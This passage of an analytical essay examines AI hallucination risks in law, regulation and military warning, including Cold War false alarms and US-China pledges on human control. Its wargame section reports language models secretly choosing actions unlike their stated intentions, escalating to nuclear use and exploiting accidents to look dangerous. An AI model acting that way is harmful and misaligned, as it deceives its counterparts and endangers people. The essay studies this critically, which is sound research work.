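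The systemic-risk duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the starting date for high-risk systems in areas such as justice, and August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, at the latest. An organization should check the dates in the current consolidated text before assuming that its supplier already has to report incidents.

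Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk fits large-scale hallucinations poorly. The definition ties the risk to "high-impact capabilities," meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold doesn't depend on how many people use the model, so a small model used in thousands of offices could spread false claims widely and still fall below it. The paper compares the Act's approach with financial regulation, which covers how institutions affect one another as well as each institution separately.

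Hacker and colleagues would instead consider the scale of the harm, whether it damages society beyond the sum of individual losses, whether it is irreversible, and whether it can cascade unpredictably. The Georgia order meets few of these criteria, because it affected one case and a higher court could vacate it. Thousands of undetected false citations that weakened trust in the courts would fit much better. A broader definition would therefore help with the kind of contamination Haber fears, but would do little about a single false citation that someone has already found.

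The usual objection to new rules is that professional duties and liability already apply. Georgia's Supreme Court suspended Leslie under its existing rules, which require lawyers to check their filings. The Nebraska court likewise held that lawyers must verify citations whether or not they use AI. Deloitte had to return part of its fee. In *Mata*, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion, which is the notification step of a recall.

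Haber replies that professional liability presumes intentional misconduct and was not designed for errors that reach thousands of users. The claim about intent does not fit the Georgia case, where the court based its sanctions on a failure to verify. The claim about scale is stronger, because these duties take effect only after someone finds the error, and they fall on the person who submitted it. Sanctions also do not fully repair the harm to others. A New York judge complained that such errors waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

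None of the sanctions described here required anyone to search for copies outside the case. An organization that buys or publishes AI-assisted work can require such a search by contract. The contract should name the person who must trace copies, set a deadline for notifying users, and give someone other than the author the final say on whether the conclusions still hold.

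## Judging whether such a failure could be catastrophic

A court can vacate an order and a consulting firm can refund a fee, but some actions leave nothing to recall. A failure is catastrophic, in the sense used here, if it does lasting harm on the scale of a whole country or more. No AI hallucination is known to have done this. For one to do so, four conditions would normally have to hold together:

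1. Someone receives a false claim about something that matters, such as an attack or an epidemic.
2. Every check between the claim and the action fails.
3. The action is very large or hard to reverse.
4. Many others make the same error at about the same time, or somebody responds to the action by escalating.

A full nuclear launch would be catastrophic even without the fourth condition. Smaller actions, such as boarding the Chinese ship, become catastrophic only if they escalate. In finance, dependence on common models could produce the shared errors, but prices can recover, as they did within minutes in 2013. Nobody can undo a missile strike, so military warning and intelligence deserve the closest scrutiny.

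### Why multiplying average rates can mislead

The chance that one false claim leads to catastrophe is

P(M) × P(A | M) × P(E | M, A),

where M means that every check misses the claim, A that a large action follows, and E that the other side escalates. The bar means "given that." As with several checkers, multiplying separately measured averages is correct only if the rates do not rise and fall together. In a crisis they probably rise together, because people are in a hurry and expect the worst. The figures below are invented.

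| | Calm (95% of false claims) | Crisis (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three checks misses the claim | 5% | 50% | 7.25% |
| A large action follows | 2% | 20% | 2.9% |
| The other side escalates | 5% | 40% | 6.75% |
| All of this happens | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 100 | |

A serious false claim has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to catastrophe. Multiplying the averages (0.0725³ × 0.029 × 0.0675) gives about 1 in 1.3 million, which is too low because almost all the risk comes from the few claims that arrive in a crisis. With 100 serious false claims a year, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be about 5 percent, whereas the averages would put it below 0.01 percent.

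If the three checks worked as well in a crisis as they do in calm conditions, the risk per claim would fall about 800-fold, to 1 in 1.6 million. Halving the model's error rate would only halve the risk, so in this example protecting the checks from haste is far more valuable than improving the model.

The calculation depends on how much haste weakens checks. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a time limit made mistaken estimates worse but not more frequent. People may also check more carefully when they know how much is at stake, which would make the true risk lower than the product of the averages.

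### The false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1983

Two Cold War alarms show how people stopped a false warning of nuclear attack under extreme time pressure. Neither involved AI.

| | United States, November 9, 1979 | Soviet Union, September 26, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| False signal | Screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack | Satellites reported one US missile launch, then four more |
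| Cause | A training scenario, usually described as a tape, was running on the live warning system | The satellites apparently mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for missiles |
| Independent evidence | Direct readings from warning satellites and radars, available at once | Ground radar, which could confirm an attack only minutes later |
| Who stopped it | Officers who compared the screens with the sensors | Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, who reported a false alarm |

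In 1979, agreement among command posts did not confirm the alarm, because their screens all showed output from the same computers. The sensors provided a real check because their readings did not depend on the training scenario. Even so, fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard, took off before officers had resolved the alarm.

Petrov had less evidence. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system, but he later said he was only about half sure. The radars then showed nothing. This check relied on one officer's judgment, and another officer might have judged differently.

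Petrov kept a false warning from reaching his superiors as a confirmed attack when relations with the United States were very tense, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Popular accounts sometimes overstate his role by crediting him with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war. He had no power to launch missiles, and his superiors could still have waited for radar confirmation.

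AI could make this cross-checking easier or harder. An intelligence official quoted in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* describes a picture for frontline operators that combines dozens, if not thousands, of data sources and updates every 15 minutes. More sources mean more chances to notice a contradiction. But if everyone sees only the combined picture, an error in combining the sources reaches everyone at once, as the training scenario did. Officers therefore need access to some sensor readings that the same software has not processed.

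People can also become too skeptical. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned in the same article that AI fakes are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. A commander who doubts everything may dismiss an accurate warning or correction.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the rule of three, 80 years without nuclear war is compatible with a yearly risk of almost 4 percent, if the risk was the same every year.

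### Wargames with language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave in simulated crises by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and both sides' choices took effect at the same time.

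Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear strikes in 76 percent. The first figure may be too high, because it appears to count every game in which a model reached or passed tactical use on the scale of options, and some of the higher options are threats or warnings. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

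GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario had a deadline.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use | 17% of appearances | 100% |
| Median highest action, where 1,000 is full nuclear war | 175 | 900 |
| Record against the other two models | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |

This suggests that a model that seems restrained in a test without a deadline may not be restrained under time pressure. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

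The game's "accident" rule is its closest equivalent to a false intelligence report. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of games. At a 10 percent chance per action, 19 nuclear-level actions would produce about that rate (1 − 0.9¹⁹).

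Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned lesser choices by GPT-5.2 into full war twice. GPT-5.2 had described its intended strike in one of those cases as "strictly limited." Models sometimes used their own accidents to appear more dangerous. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions of any kind, so they were unlikely to respond to a mistaken one with restraint.

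The rules help explain these results. On each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides reached full nuclear war on the same turn. A model that escalated may therefore have been playing well under rules that understate the harm of nuclear war. The three models are no longer current, and 21 games are too few to estimate rates precisely.

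Payne summarizes two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found that the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. The comparison with people makes the second study more useful for judging AI advisers, but experts playing a game do not feel the fear or responsibility that real commanders do, or work within a chain of command.

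Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The experiments give some reason to worry that advice from models might push people toward escalation. They do not show whether commanders would follow that advice or catch a hallucination in an intelligence report. Researchers could test this by planting false reports in exercises for officers and varying whether the officers have a deadline and whether they have an AI adviser.

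### What a promise of human involvement secures

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after their talks in Shenzhen included the agreement. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence," the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

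The scope of Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI is unclear. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as referring first to "any military decisions" and later only to a "major military operation." The narrower version might not cover sending a few aircraft to intercept a ship, which could still start a larger conflict.

President Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower but better documented promise earlier, in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced this in a statement, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Two months before, a summit in Seoul had adopted a similar principle in a legally non-binding declaration that China did not sign (Fortune, 2024).

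If both countries keep the 2026 promise, no machine will start a major attack without a person taking part. That person may notice something wrong, as Petrov did, and others can hold them responsible. But people made every decision in the ship case and still prepared to act on a chatbot's mistake. An officer who has three minutes to approve an AI's summary would satisfy the promise but provide little protection against such a mistake.

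Human involvement can substantially reduce the risk only if the officer has evidence the AI has not processed, time to examine it and the authority to refuse. The officer must also know which parts of the report came from AI. Bessent's description includes none of these conditions. The promise also lets AI influence what officers consider. In the war with Iran, the US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to analyze data and recommend potential operations, according to the South China Morning Post.

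After a mistake, a channel between the two governments could let one side explain its action before the other responds. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), the think tank CNAS argued that the two countries could agree on measures to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on military technology. After an earlier summit in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The side receiving an explanation might still suspect a trick, particularly if governments exploit accidents as Payne's models did. Evidence that it could check would make the explanation more convincing.

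### Could smaller failures add up?

In the risks described so far, one false claim leads quickly to disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that a disaster could also build up slowly. An existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses much of its potential to thrive. In the usual "decisive" scenario, an extremely capable AI causes a sudden catastrophe. In the "accumulative" scenario, many smaller failures weaken society until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

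In Kasirzadeh's account, a disturbance becomes catastrophic in four steps. It starts in one place, spreads through connected systems, grows along the way and pushes them past a threshold. It can grow through error cascades, in which other AI systems build on a flawed output, or through feedback loops. Economic, political and military systems are connected, so a failure in one can weaken the others' ability to cope.

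An imagined world in 2040 illustrates the argument. It combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Most of these harms come from misuse or rapid automation rather than hallucinations. Hallucinations could contribute mainly by weakening the shared ways people verify what is true.

The argument is plausible because a regulator who examines each failure separately may find every one tolerable. Suppose failures add 10 units of damage to society each year, and institutions repair 30 percent of the existing damage. Total damage levels off at about 33 units (10/0.3). If that damage then weakens the institutions so that they repair only 15 percent, the total rises toward 67. If society collapses at 50 units, it would reach that point in the fifth year after repair slowed, even though failures still added only 10 units a year.

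In this example, the outcome depends on whether the damage reduces society's capacity for repair. Kasirzadeh does not measure that capacity and leaves the value of the critical threshold to other work. The theory also allows for temporary recoveries, so a few good years would not refute it. It describes a way society could collapse but does not estimate how likely this is.

### Could institutions learn fast enough?

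Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more optimistic view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that even if AI methods are invented quickly, building useful products with them and getting people to adopt those products takes decades, because organizations have to change how they work and errors in important tasks have serious consequences. In their view, this gives institutions time to find problems and respond.

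Their evidence includes about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk. Most still use decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of testing. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall to which automated trading probably contributed, authorities introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading.

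Widespread access to AI also does not mean that work depends on it. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Use has grown since, but Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that only 16 percent of US employees used AI daily in the third quarter of 2026.

One of the essay's own examples also shows the drawback of learning from failure. A tool sold by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Researchers eventually exposed the problem, but only after hospitals had started using the tool. Society can learn this way from failures that affect some patients or briefly disrupt a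 market, but not from a nuclear war.

The argument about slow adoption is weakest for the military. The South China Morning Post reports that the US military used AI more extensively in the war with Iran than in any previous war. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulators often enforce caution in high-risk uses, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices. A military that wants to make decisions faster than its rivals has a strong reason to adopt AI quickly, and no comparable outside regulator makes it wait.

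The two positions are closer on policy than on forecasts. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says the essay should have been clearer about the value of resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures, against diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by the same authors, argues that relying on a single chokepoint is brittle and that resilience spreads defenses across society. Kasirzadeh's argument also implies that preserving society's ability to recover is essential.

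### Evidence that would separate the views

Better measurements could show whether institutions are learning or losing ground.

| What to measure | Would support accumulation | Would support adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | More errors reach the last check, and the same causes recur | Routine checks stop errors earlier, and causes stop recurring |
| Catch rates under time pressure | Several checks weaken together | Checks remain effective and largely independent |
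| Recovery after failures | Takes longer each time | Gets faster |
| Effects on other sectors | Failures spread | Failures stay local |

The number of near misses is hard to interpret because it also rises when people become more willing to report them. Knowing which check stopped each error is more useful. Suppose 100 serious false claims enter a process with three checks, and the first stops 80.

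| | Later checks stop 80% of what reaches them | Later checks stop 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the second check | 16 | 5 |
| Stopped by the third check | 3 | 4 |
| Not stopped | 1 | 11 |

Near-miss reports would not include the last row, but the other rows help estimate it. If the second and third checks are equally effective, dividing the number of errors the third stops by the number the second stops estimates the share that each misses. When the third check stops nearly as many errors as the second, many more are probably getting through.

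Exercises can measure failures that nobody would otherwise report. In the crisis example above, all three checks miss 12.5 percent of false claims (0.5³), whereas multiplying their average miss rates would give about 0.04 percent. Suppose a team runs 20 exercises under realistic time pressure, each with one planted false claim. If the true rate is 12.5 percent, there is a 93 percent chance that all three checks will miss the claim in at least one exercise. If it is 0.04 percent, the chance is less than 1 percent. However, 20 successes would not prove that the process is safe enough for nuclear warning.

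Much of this evidence would be secret, because military organizations have little reason to publish their reviewers' miss rates. They could still share anonymized near misses and exercise results with allies or an independent body that has security clearance.

Governments have to make some decisions before such evidence exists. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call this the "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Near-miss reporting and timed exercises are sensible early steps because their burden is small compared with the possible harm, they can be changed easily, and they produce the missing evidence. For irreversible actions, a government should also require confirmation from an independent source without waiting to learn which view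 of society's long-term prospects is right.
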